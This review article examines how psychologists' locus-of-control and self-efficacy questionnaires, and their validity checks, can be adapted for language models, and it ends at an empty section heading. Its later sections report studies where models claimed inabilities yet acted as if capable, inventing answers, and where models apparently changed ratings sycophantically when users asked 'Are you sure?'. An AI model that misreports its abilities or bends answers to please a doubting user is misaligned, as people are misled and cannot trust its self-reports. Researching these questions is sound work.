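# Measuring Locus of Control and Other Psychological Constructs in Language Models

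## Locus of control and how psychologists measure a trait

Language models are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, they can answer questions, write code and hold conversations, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Psychologists and computer scientists now give these models human questionnaires on personality, values or moral judgement, and treat the answers as measurements of the model. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics* and trace it back to 1964, when a program by Evans solved parts of intelligence tests. Personality questionnaires, unlike intelligence tests, have no answer key, so whoever uses one has to show by other means that the score measures what they take it to measure.

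Psychologists use the word construct for an attribute that they cannot observe directly and must infer from answers or behaviour. For example, an observer might infer shyness from seeing someone leave a party early. Ye and colleagues use the word more narrowly for models, to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that any experience or inner psychological state lies behind it. This narrower definition still leaves open whether a pattern in a model's questionnaire answers extends to anything else the model does.

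Locus of control is the degree to which someone believes that outcomes depend on their own actions (internal) or on chance, fate or other people (external). It is one of the older psychological constructs that researchers have applied to language models.

### Rotter's scale and its successors

The American psychologist Julian Rotter developed the idea of locus of control in the 1950s as part of social learning theory, which explains behaviour by the expectations people form from past rewards and punishments. For example, a student learns to expect a link between studying and good grades if studying has led to good grades before, but not if grades have seemed random. *The Internal-External Locus of Control Short Scale-4 (IE-4)* (Nießen, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) describes how, in Rotter's account, such expectations spread from one situation to similar ones until they form a stable trait.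 Rotter treated internal and external belief as opposite ends of a single dimension.

Rotter's 1966 questionnaire, the I-E scale, has 29 pairs of statements. One pair is "Many of the unhappy things in people's lives are partly due to bad luck" and "People's misfortunes result from the mistakes they make". Respondents must choose the statement in each pair that they more strongly believe, "rather than the one you think you should choose", according to the instructions reproduced online by UC San Diego. Six pairs are filler, on subjects such as school athletics, to disguise the questionnaire's purpose. The score is the number of external choices among the other 23.

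On questionnaires with agree–disagree ratings, some people agree with almost anything, which distorts their scores. Psychologists call this tendency acquiescence. Forced choice avoids this problem because respondents can't agree with both statements in a pair. Rotter also varied the order of the statements. In the scoring key published by the University of Wisconsin, the external statement comes first in 12 pairs and second in 11, so a respondent who always picks the first option scores 12, near the middle of the range.

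The format does not fix the mixture of subjects, though. Five of the scored pairs concern politics or war, three concern exams and grades, and the rest cover friendship, leadership and luck in general. Someone who thinks studying helps but voting is futile may get the same middling score as someone who has moderate views on every subject.

Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, found at least two groups in Rotter's scale, whereas a single dimension would produce only one. In 1972 Hanna Levenson replaced the single dimension with three: internality, powerful others and chance. *Perceived Control*, Thompson and Schlehofer's guide for the US National Cancer Institute, describes her questionnaire as 24 statements, eight for each dimension, rated from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). One chance item is "To a great extent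 my life is controlled by accidental happenings". The two external beliefs are worth separating because an employee who thinks managers decide promotions has a motive to seek their favor, while one who thinks promotions are a matter of luck does not.

Nießen and colleagues report that later research did not clearly support Levenson's three-way division, but the scale remains in use. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the measurement invariance of Free Will and Determinism Plus scale*, gave a Chinese translation of Levenson's scale to respondents in a study of belief in free will. The first round of their survey mistakenly offered seven response options instead of six, so they set aside that round's locus of control answers and gave up on comparing the two rounds. Their decision suggests that psychologists are strict about a scale's response format.

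Even 24 statements are too many for a general social survey, where one trait may get half a minute. *The IE-4* (Kovaleva, 2012) presents a four-item German scale for such surveys. Kovaleva and colleagues wrote 20 candidate items from Rotter's definition, checked that people understood them, and kept two internal and two external ones. In the English version, "If I work hard, I will succeed" is internal and "Fate often gets in the way of my plans" is external. The other two are about being one's own boss and having others determine what one does, at work or in private life. Researchers have had to reword these two for language models. Respondents rate each item from 1, "does not apply at all", to 5, "applies completely", and the researcher averages the internal and external ratings separately. Nießen and colleagues advise against a combined total because, in their view, a person can score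 high on both.

### Control beliefs and their neighbours

In everyday talk, people often confuse locus of control with self-efficacy, perceived behavioural control and attribution. A student preparing for a chemistry exam can illustrate all four. She believes that in life generally, exams included, people get out what they put in, which is an internal locus of control. She doubts that she can learn to balance the harder equations, so she has low self-efficacy for that task. Self-efficacy is belief in one's ability to carry out a task or cope with a difficulty. She also works night shifts, so she judges that studying every evening is neither easy nor fully up to her. Psychologists call this kind of judgement about a particular act perceived behavioural control. After failing the exam, she blames unfair questions. This is an attribution, the cause a person gives for an outcome that has already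 occurred.

Her case shows why one of these cannot stand in for another. She has an internal locus of control but gives an external attribution, and the two are consistent because the questions may really have been unfair. Simply Psychology's *Locus of Control* distinguishes locus of control, which concerns expectations about future events, from attributional style, which concerns how people explain past successes and failures. An attribution can still be evidence of an expectation, but separating the person's habit from the facts of the case requires many attributions, about outcomes with different real causes.

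The distinction between self-efficacy and perceived behavioural control is less settled. Icek Ajzen, whose theory of planned behaviour explains actions by intentions and perceived control over the act, wrote in 1991 that the two terms were interchangeable. TheoryHub's *Theory of Planned Behaviour* notes that later authors have disagreed. Thompson and Schlehofer quote a typical item for perceived behavioural control: "Whether or not I eat a low fat diet is entirely up to me". The item gives those later authors some support, because someone can agree with it and still doubt that they have the discipline for the diet.

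The term "control belief" covers any belief, stated or implied, about how far one's own actions determine outcomes, including locus of control, self-efficacy and perceived behavioural control. These beliefs overlap in people. In data from Nießen and colleagues, internal locus of control correlated with general self-efficacy at .38 in the United Kingdom and .51 in Germany. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Squaring these figures gives the variance the two measures share, roughly 14 and 26 per cent, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

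### What a scale for people has to pass

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when a researcher repeats it or varies its items. The simplest check is to give the same people the same questionnaire twice, some weeks apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. A second check needs only one sitting. If several items measure one thing, people who agree with the first should tend to agree with the others, and a coefficient of internal consistency summarises how closely their answers match this pattern. A measurement can be reliable and still be wrong, like a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high, and neither check can establish what the items measure.

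Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) sets out several kinds of this evidence for tests of language models. Content validity requires that the items cover all the important parts of the construct, so a locus of control scale with no items about luck would lack it. Convergent validity means that scores agree with other measures of the same or a closely similar construct. Discriminant validity means that scores do not agree too closely with measures of something else. For example, a locus of control scale whose scores closely tracked cheerfulness might actually be measuring cheerfulness.

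Those checks can all be done with questionnaires alone. Criterion validity is whether scores are related to an outcome that the construct should influence, and it is called predictive validity when the outcome comes later. Thompson and Schlehofer cite a 1979 study in which smokers with more internal scores were more successful at quitting. Ecological validity is a test's relevance to real settings. Developers of language model tests do not routinely check these forms of validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that only 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

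The validation of the English IE-4 shows how much work even a very short human scale takes. Nießen and colleagues surveyed adults online in January 2018, with quotas for age, gender and education. They removed about 8 per cent of respondents for signs of careless answering, such as taking less than a second per item, which left 468 people in the UK and 474 in Germany. Of these, 111 in the UK and 117 in Germany answered again three to four weeks later. The main coefficients were as follows.

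| Measure | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Retest correlation, internal score | .71 | .67 |
| Retest correlation, external score | .64 | .61 |
| Internal consistency, internal items | .59 | .67 |
| Internal consistency, external items | .63 | .59 |
| Internal score with general self-efficacy | .38 | .51 |
| Internal score with self-esteem | .27 | .40 |
| Internal score with exaggerating one's good qualities | .27 | .29 |
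| Internal score with income | .16 | .25 |
| Internal score with external score | .12 | −.29 |

Nießen and colleagues judge the reliability sufficient for research but advise against using the scale to diagnose individuals. That seems right, because two items meant to cover a broad belief will not agree very closely, and with a retest reliability around .65, one person's score can change considerably between tests.

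The evidence for the scale's validity is mixed. Earlier work found that the German original correlated at .92 to .99 with an older six-item locus of control scale, which is strong convergent evidence. The 2018 survey had no room for a second locus of control scale in either language. Most of the other comparisons are with self-reports from the same sitting. Income is the closest to an outside criterion, and it correlates only modestly with the internal score. In the UK, the internal score correlated equally strongly with self-esteem and with exaggerating one's good qualities. Some of what looks like internal control may therefore be social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good.

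The last row of the table shows an odd difference between the two countries. In Germany, people who scored high on internal control tended to score low on external control, as Rotter would have expected, but in the UK the two scores had a slight positive correlation. Nießen and colleagues speculatively suggest national differences such as socialisation. Another possible explanation is acquiescence. All four items state their belief positively, so a respondent who agrees with everything scores as both internal and external, and enough such respondents would push the correlation upwards.

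A scale also has to work the same way in every group a researcher wants to compare, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Duan and colleagues describe three levels of it. At the first, the items cluster the same way in every group. At the second, each item is equally closely tied to its construct in every group, so researchers can compare correlations. At the third, people with the same level of the trait give the same average answer to each item whichever group they belong to, and only then can researchers compare average levels. The IE-4 reached the second level but not the third. German respondents averaged 4.02 on internal control and British respondents 3.40, but the item "If I work hard, I will succeed" behaved differently in the two countries, and Nießen and colleagues warn users not to compare averages across nations unless their own data reach the third level. This problem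 arose between two samples of European adults, even though professional translators had worked on the wording. Comparing a model's average with a human average also requires the third level, but between groups that differ much more.

### How a language model answers a rating question

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. Ye and colleagues write this as P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ), where xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is the text before it, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A rating is one of these tokens. Suppose the text so far contains "If I work hard, I will succeed" and a request for a number from 1 to 5, and the model gives the numbers 1 to 5 (invented) probabilities of 2, 8, 20, 60 and 10 per cent.

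The recorded answer then depends on which of several defensible methods the researcher uses. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, and the answer is 4 every time. Otherwise it draws at random according to the probabilities, and a parameter called temperature (T) controls how far the draw favours the likely options. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are and the model answers 4 in 60 per cent of draws. At 0.5 the share rises to about 86 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 39 per cent. A researcher could also skip the drawing and compute the average rating from the probabilities, which here is 3.68.

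The probabilities depend on all the text so far. Many applications begin with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the model's role and manner. A model whose system prompt makes it a motivational coach may well rate hard work higher than one with no such instructions. When several items are given in the same conversation, the text also includes the model's earlier ratings, and a 4 on the first item can make a 4 on the second more likely. A fresh conversation contains only the item and the instructions. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the rating depends on that reasoning, which can vary from one run to the next.

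A model's answers also depend on how it was trained. A base model has only learned to predict text, so it continues a questionnaire as a plausible document might. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further, often with human judgements of its answers, to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Most public chatbots are instruction-tuned, and Ye and colleagues note that most evaluation research therefore concentrates on them. Their answers may reflect the manner of a helpful assistant as much as any trait. The test may also have been in either kind of model's training data. Rotter's items and their scoring key are on public web pages, and a model trained on those pages may reproduce their content, a problem that Ye and colleagues discuss as data contamination.

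A thousand answers from one model to the same question can't be treated as a sample of a thousand respondents. With the invented probabilities above, a thousand draws at temperature 1 would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.84 points, almost the same as the German respondents' 0.85 on that item, but the two figures measure different things. The German figure mostly reflects differences between people, along with some error. The model's figure reflects random draws from one fixed set of probabilities, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 halves it. More draws estimate those probabilities more precisely for that model and wording, but add no information about other models or wordings.

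Psychologists' usual statistics have the same problem. The British respondents' ratings of the two internal items correlated at .43, meaning that people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. If a researcher asks a model each item many times, in a fresh conversation each time and with the same settings, the answers are independent. The expected correlation is therefore zero, even if the model strongly and consistently favours internal answers on both items. A researcher who applied the usual formula for internal consistency to these data would conclude that the items have nothing in common. Asking both items in one conversation may produce a correlation, but that may be because the first answer influences the second.

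A person's score also gets much of its meaning from a norm group, a representative sample that shows whether a score of 3.7 is high or low. The natural counterpart for models would be a sample of different models, each answering as one respondent. Such samples are small, and the models in them are not independent, because developers train many models on overlapping text and build some directly from others.

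## Deciding what control over outcomes means for a language model

A person who rates the statement "If I work hard, I will succeed" knows who "I" is, but when a language model rates it, "I" could refer to several things. The researcher has to choose one before interpreting the score. That choice also determines which outcomes matter, since success for a chat assistant is different from success for a program that edits files on someone's computer.

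### Who "I" refers to

The broadest choice is the trained model itself, the parameters that stay the same in every conversation. A model does nothing between conversations, so "outcome" could only mean something like how its tasks turn out on the whole. Because the same parameters can produce a motivational coach or a gloomy novelist, the score would also have to hold across many system prompts, which is hard to achieve. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, whose personality scores stayed stable for about four months but shifted when prompts assigned it a character. The stable scores described how the model answers by default, which is only part of what it can produce.

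Most users encounter only that default, the assistant character that developers create through further training. If the score describes the assistant, "I" refers to a helpful program with a name and a certain manner, and the outcomes are whether users get correct answers or working code. Developers may also train the assistant to describe itself in certain ways, such as an AI without feelings or goals, and its questionnaire answers will partly reflect that training.

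A researcher could instead study the assistant at one point in one conversation. After four failed attempts to fix a bug, it may rate its control over the fifth attempt lower than it rated its control at the start. That would be a temporary state, which a researcher measuring a lasting trait would treat as noise. Lin cautions that if several items are asked in the same conversation, the answers may agree only because the model keeps its text coherent.

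An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, such as by searching the web or running code. Its outcomes are events outside the conversation. If a coding agent can't get a test to pass because it lacks permission to change the relevant file, the computer's records will show that. A researcher can therefore compare how much control the agent reports with how much it had, which is rarely possible for a person's control over their career or health.

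Finally, the score may describe the people who wrote the training text. A base model that continues a questionnaire may answer as a plausible human respondent who has a boss, a career and a history of bad luck. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), who present a set of psychological tests for models in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, note that a model's answers reflect many characters from its training data. On this reading, the "I" in the questionnaire refers to no particular person, and a high external score means that people who write such text often express external beliefs.

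Whether we assess a model alone or with its tools can reverse the correct answer to an item. Li, Huang and colleagues asked models to rate the statement that they can access real-time information. The accurate answer is no for a model on its own and yes for the same model with a web search tool.

### When the external answer is simply true

This problem is worse for locus of control items, because some of the external ones fairly describe an assistant. Suppose an assistant answers the four items of the IE-4 as accurately as it can. It is not its own boss, so it gives that item a 1. Its developers, the writer of the system prompt and the user mainly determine what it does, so it gives the item about being determined by others a 5. It has no plans of its own for fate to get in the way of, so it gives the fate item a 1. It gives a 3 to the item about succeeding through hard work, because it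 is unclear what hard work would be for an assistant.

These invented answers give an internal score of 2 and an external score of 3. Each answer is reasonable, but together they give almost no information about how the assistant expects its tasks to turn out. The assistant would still seem to have unusually little belief in its own control if we compared its internal score with the British adult average of 3.40.

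Human scales have a milder version of the same weakness. A prisoner is right to agree that other people determine what he does, but a psychologist who knows his circumstances can take them into account. People's circumstances also vary a great deal, and a scale can still pick up differences in belief among people who live in similar conditions. Assistants are nearly all in the same position. If they answered accurately, they would give almost the same ratings, and the remaining differences would mostly show how literally each one takes the statement.

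An accurate answer also may not be a report on anything inside the model. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) discusses Morris and Plunkett's concern that a model can describe an internal state correctly even though that state played no part in producing the description. For example, a model may agree that others determine what it does because its training text describes AI assistants that way. The paper also cites Song and colleagues, who found that models had no privileged access to their own understanding of language.

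One way around the problem is to use statements about people in general, such as "success usually comes from effort." These are as true or false for an assistant as for anyone else, but they measure what the model's answers imply about people's control, which may differ from what they imply about its own. Researchers can also ask the model to explain specific events, or they can reword the items around tasks the model performs, which requires knowing how much control it has over those tasks.

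### What would make it a trait

Even when researchers agree on who "I" is, they disagree about what a model's score could describe. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) use "traits" as a metaphor. In their account, training text contains "sediments" of the personalities, values and beliefs of its many authors, and a model unavoidably picks up regularities from them. They say models exhibit, "or, more precisely, mimic", human characteristics.

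They tested this on older models that classify text instead of holding conversations. For each questionnaire item, they recorded the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers, so the results did not depend on random sampling. The English-language models had very similar profiles, with high agreeableness and extraversion and low neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion). One multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored higher on agreeableness in English than in German. Pellert and colleagues suggest that the translation of the items or differences between the English and German training text could explain the gap. If the training text is responsible, even "the average author" is too vague a description of whom a score represents, because the language of the questionnaire changes which authors the score reflects.

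The metaphor still commits Pellert and colleagues to a factual claim, because they expect the traits a model acquires to influence what it does in practical uses such as screening job applicants. If a model's fatalism score were unrelated to anything else it wrote, there would be little reason to call fatalism a trait of the model, even metaphorically.

A second view leaves out the authors and treats a trait as a measurable property of the model's output, without assuming that a mind produces it. The work of Serapio-García and colleagues on personality in models fits this view. For instance, a model with a high neuroticism score should use more negative emotion words when it writes freely. A researcher applying this view to control beliefs would look for a link between internal locus of control scores and, say, how often an agent tries a different approach after an error.

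Lin requires more than a correlation to consider a test valid. The review adopts the condition, proposed by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues in 2004, that the attribute must exist in whoever takes the test and differences in the attribute must cause differences in the score. A model might agree with "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that models have these. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a regularity in output that researchers mistake for a psychological attribute. Plausible answers from a model are not enough to show that a scale validated for people is also valid for models.

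Lin calls the approach a dual-validity framework because it combines this question with a second one, whether an experiment supports a causal claim. The second question is difficult with models because they fill in background that the researcher never mentioned. In a study by Gui and Toubia that Lin describes, raising a product's price from $5 to $8 led a model to assume that competitors' prices and other market conditions had changed too. The same problem could arise when a researcher tests whether a model rates its control lower after being told that it has failed three times. The model may infer that the task is impossible, and a lower rating would then be a sensible estimate rather than a sign that its general outlook had shifted.

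How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) separates four uses of a model: as a tool for a task such as coding text, as the object of study, as a simulator of human respondents, and as a model of how human thinking works. "This assistant rates internal items higher than external ones across rewordings" is a claim about the model as the object of study. "This assistant answers as British adults do" also requires a match with human data, including its spread and correlations. A researcher would need evidence about the model's internal processes to claim that the assistant's control beliefs work the way a person's do.

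Lin also proposes a naming rule to keep researchers from treating two different things as one because they share a name. A researcher should start with a label for the measured behaviour and add a qualified psychological label, such as "conscientiousness-analogous response patterns", only after arguing that part of the original theory carries over. The researcher should use the unqualified human term only after showing that the scale works the same way in models and people. Under this rule, a study of an agent might report "rated dependence of task outcomes on the agent's own actions" and leave "locus of control" out of its title.

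Lin's own worked example suggests that careful naming is not enough. Lin renames "LLM selfhood" as "self-referential response consistency". In a sample item, a user writes "Tell me about quantum entanglement", which could refer to the physics, a metaphor or a film. The model chooses between answering directly, offering several interpretations, asking what the user means, and covering everything briefly. A model with a fixed habit for ambiguous requests could choose the same option every time and score as consistent, but the item gives little reason to think that this consistency is related to how the model refers to itself.

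Human scales often fall short of Lin's standard, which is one objection to it. Levenson's scale, for example, remains in use although later research did not clearly support its division into three parts. But psychologists can safely assume that people have expectations about their own lives, even when they disagree about how to categorize them. It is fair to ask for more evidence about models because the corresponding assumption about them is in dispute. All three views call for the same next step, which is to test whether the score correlates with anything besides other questionnaire answers. They differ over how much a successful test would prove.

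### Self-efficacy on a human scale

A brief search found no published scores for a language model on a locus of control scale, though some may exist. Researchers have used the IE-4 in studies of AI, but with people as the respondents. *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (2025), for example, used it before and after a writing task to see whether help from GPT-4 changed participants' sense of control. The direct evidence about models therefore comes from studies of related constructs, mainly self-efficacy and fatalism.

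In 2023, Huang and colleagues gave models the General Self-Efficacy Scale as part of PsychoBench, an early collection of psychological tests. Li, Huang and colleagues doubted that the results meant much, and pointed to an item about being able to get one's way when someone else is opposed. It is hard to say what a chatbot would mean by agreeing with that item.

*Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Jackson, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale with ten newer models. The models rated ten statements from 1 ("not at all true") to 4 ("exactly true"), so totals can range from 10 to 40. Each model answered under four conditions: with no task beforehand, after three maths questions, after three common-sense questions, and after summarising three texts. The models received no feedback on how well they had done. The totals were as follows.

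| Model | No task | Maths | Common sense | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 19 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |

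The models averaged 23.58 on the self-efficacy scale, compared with 29.55 for people in earlier research. Jackson and colleagues describe this as below human norms, but the comparison can't show that models have less self-efficacy than people. National averages range from about 20 in Japan to 33 in Costa Rica, and nobody has shown that the scale works the same way for models as for people.

The last row is the most informative. With no task, Qwen3-30B gave every statement the lowest rating. After three maths questions, its total was 30, slightly above the human average. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because Jackson and colleagues repeated each questionnaire three times and 95 per cent of the item ratings were identical. The models' written reasons suggest that the change came from how Qwen3-30B interpreted the statements. Given the same statement in the no-task condition, Qwen3-30B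 rejected "effort" as inapplicable to it, while GPT-5 treated effort as its capacity to work through a problem when it has enough context. Qwen3-30B may have switched to something like GPT-5's interpretation once the conversation contained problems it had just solved.

Jackson and colleagues call this a construct mismatch. The items presuppose human effort, coping and intention, so a model whose training discourages it from describing itself in human terms will score lower regardless of its abilities. The item scores also fit this explanation. Averaged over the ten models, the statement about getting what one wants from an opponent scored 1.1 to 1.2, depending on the condition, while "When I am confronted with a problem, I can usually find several solutions" scored 3.4 to 3.7. Finding solutions is ordinary work for an assistant, but agreeing with the statement about an opponent would mean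 claiming a readiness to override people, which developers have good reason to train out of a model. A low rating on that statement lowers the self-efficacy total but isn't evidence that the model doubts it can do any task.

Jackson and colleagues also conclude that the scores do not reliably track performance. This holds in their data, but the test was weak because all ten models answered every maths and common-sense question correctly, leaving no differences in performance to track. Models with equal results in these two conditions still rated themselves very differently, from 18 to 31 in both. Only the summaries varied in quality, and each model wrote just three. Most errors came from the medical note. Grok 4, with the highest total, and GPT-4o, with one of the lower ones, also missed details in at least one other text. A fair test of whether scores track performance would need many tasks,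 hard enough for some models to fail.

After each questionnaire, the researchers asked questions such as "Are you sure?" and repeated them after any revision until the model said it was certain. When models changed their ratings, the total fell by an average of 1.3 points. Gemma 3 27B fell from 21 to 10 after three follow-ups in the summary condition, while Claude Sonnet 4 often expressed uncertainty but never changed a number. Jackson and colleagues read the general fall as a sign that the first ratings were mild overestimates. They acknowledge that it could also reflect sycophancy, since a user who asks "Are you sure?" seems to doubt the answer. Sycophancy seems at least as likely for Gemma. A total of 10 means it rated even "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort" as not at all true, which is an implausible correction from a model that had just answered every maths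 and common-sense question correctly in other sessions.

### A questionnaire written for models

Li, Huang and colleagues avoided the human wording by redefining self-efficacy as a model's confidence that it can handle users' requests. Their LLM Self-Efficacy questionnaire has six statements about abilities, including spotting errors in a user's input, interpreting non-text data, and answering complex questions in fields such as medicine. Models rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers specified the model alone, without external tools or databases, so it is clear what "I" refers to.

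The researchers checked the answers with a second version that swapped "can" and "cannot". A model that gives 90 to "can" should give about 10 to "cannot", so they subtracted each reversed rating from 100 and compared the results with the original ratings. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

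They then compared the ratings with 930 test questions of the same six types, many of which a model without tools could not properly answer. For each type, they calculated how often the model answered as if it had the ability. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B judged the answers, and the researchers settled any disagreements. The table shows the self-ratings and results, both out of 100, for two of the six types.

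| Model | Non-text data: self-rating | Non-text data: in practice | Senses and physical action: self-rating | Senses and physical action: in practice | Kappa, "can" and "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 21 | .97 |
| GLM-4 | 91 | 21 | 0 | 40 | .93 |
| Llama 3 70B | 30 | 54 | 0 | 64 | .92 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 53 | 0 | 52 | .90 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | .88 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 65 | 60 | 87 | .00 |
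| ChatGPT | 56 | 41 | 40 | 55 | −.01 |

Mistral 7B, ChatGPT and Qwen-Turbo (−.08) failed the reversal check. ChatGPT failed partly because all six of its self-ratings were between 40 and 61, and kappa is usually low when ratings vary so little. Mistral 7B's ratings ran from 0 to 100, so a narrow range can't explain its failure. Mistral 7B's answers to the "can" statements are therefore poor evidence of any stable belief about its abilities.

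A model could pass the check and still behave differently from how it described itself. Mixtral 8x7B answered the two versions very consistently and gave itself 10 for handling non-text data, yet it responded to 53 per cent of requests involving such data as if it could handle them. Someone who asked it to describe the people in a photo might well have received an invented description. Llama 3 70B showed a similar gap on requests involving the senses and physical action. These are old models, and many current ones do process images, so we can infer little from these figures about today's assistants. However, the results still show that a model can answer two versions of a questionnaire consistently without its answers matching its behaviour.

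However, some of the gaps may arise because the self-rating covered a whole field while the test questions covered its hardest part. GPT-4 rated itself 71 on professional questions but answered only about 1 per cent of them without admitting a limit. One of those questions was about the exact toxin that causes Haff disease, a rare muscle illness. Researchers had not identified the toxin, so a model can be good at medicine and still be right to say that it doesn't know.

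The questionnaire works better than the human scale when read literally, because its statements are meant to be true or false of the model. But its ratings can then reflect how well the model knows its abilities rather than how confident it is. For example, a model might correctly rate itself 0 for physical action and 100 for knowing that it is an AI, and the average of the two would not be a meaningful level of confidence. Self-efficacy in people is mainly interesting when the outcome is uncertain, as when a student takes a hard course. Only some of the six statements, such as the one about professional questions, come close to describing an uncertain outcome.

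### Fatalism and the pull of agreement

In *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Wan (2025) come closest to measuring external locus of control. They built a questionnaire based on Cultural Theory, which sorts social attitudes into four worldviews: hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism. Of the eight parts of fatalism, belief in fate, external attribution, social helplessness and low social agency are closely related to external locus of control. Others, such as acceptance of inequality and a negative attitude to social change, are political attitudes that someone with a strong belief in personal control could also hold.

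GPT-4o generated and checked the 640 statements, 160 for each worldview, and human experts then reviewed them. The statements concern society, so the respondent's own situation matters less than it does in the IE-4. However, a low fatalism score reflects only views about people and institutions, and does not show whether a model's answers about its own tasks would imply much control over them.

The researchers tested 28 models on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and reported nine in detail. Most of the nine averaged below the midpoint of 3 on fatalism, with Gemini 2.0 Flash lowest at 2.57. On individualism, which includes crediting success to individual effort, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 4.21. These results lean towards internal control, but even the lowest fatalism score is only mild disagreement with fatalism.

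Internal consistency for fatalism was .995, higher than for any human scale described so far, largely because the scale has 160 statements. At that length, an average correlation of roughly .57 between statements is enough to produce .995. Some models may also agree more readily than others with any statement, which would raise the figure even if the models did not differ in fatalism.

Li, Li and Wan then tested whether social information changed the answers. Telling models that other participants would see their responses and might rely on them had little effect, though the fatalism score of GLM-4 9B moved slightly towards the midpoint. The researchers also told each model that none, one or four of five participants had agreed with its earlier stance. In this condition, fatalism and individualism scores moved most, but models differed widely. GPT-4o's fatalism score did not change detectably,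 while those of GLM-4 9B and Llama 3.3 70B rose towards the midpoint as reported agreement increased.

That rise is odd because these models had leaned against fatalism, so a prompt saying that four out of five participants agreed with them should, if anything, have strengthened the rejection. Li, Li and Wan conclude that approval reinforces the views a model already favours and leads some models to reject other views less strongly. A simpler explanation for both effects may be that the more agreement the prompt mentions, the more the model agrees with whatever statement comes next, which would raise scores on egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism alike. This explanation only works if most of the fatalism statements are worded so that agreement counts as fatalism. Adding statements that reject fatalism would test it, because a model that was just agreeing more would endorse those more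 strongly too.

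## Adapting a human questionnaire and giving it to a model

Li, Huang and colleagues wrote their self-efficacy statements for models from scratch. Many other researchers start from a scale that psychologists have already validated in people, because new statements lack that evidence. But the evidence from people becomes less relevant with every change that makes the scale fit a model better. Rewording may turn an item about a belief into one about a fact, and a prompt that gets a model to answer may also change the answer.

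### Choosing and rewording the items

The researcher first has to decide which items a model could sensibly answer. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first ask whether the items appropriately describe language models when they evaluate tests of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience). *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes a questionnaire for conversational agents. Its developers concluded that many human items, such as one about keeping things neat and tidy, do not transfer to machines. They wrote most of their 127 items themselves and cut the list to 90 after four experts reviewed it.

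An assistant has no true answer to an item about its body, job or childhood, so the researcher has to delete or rewrite it. Deletion leaves the other items as psychologists validated them, but part of the construct may go unmeasured. The IE-4 has only two items for each kind of control, so deleting one removes half a subscale. Rewriting keeps the coverage, but the researcher has to show that the new item measures the same thing. A useful check is to ask the model to explain each rating in writing. Jackson and colleagues did this and noticed that two models interpreted "effort" differently.

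A third option is to keep the human wording and have the model answer as a person. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) did this in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* by giving the model a short human biography to answer from. Items about parties or tidiness then make sense, but the score describes the character rather than the assistant.

Rewording can also make an item's purpose less obvious. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that established items contain clear cues about what they measure, so a model can recognise the trait and give a socially desirable answer. The paper rewrites the items to hide those cues. For locus of control, this might mean asking about a specific failed task instead of success in general. But a disguised item usually contains more detail, and the model may respond to that detail.

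Researchers also add reverse-worded partners, as Li, Huang and colleagues did with "can" and "cannot". The questionnaire in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) includes two pairs of contradictory statements and exact repeats of two items. The partner for an internal locus of control item should only deny the internal belief, because the IE-4 treats internal and external control as separate dimensions. "If I work hard, I will succeed" can be paired with "Working hard makes little difference to whether I succeed", but not with "Success is a matter of luck", which is an external item in its own right.

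### Answer format, prompt and sampling

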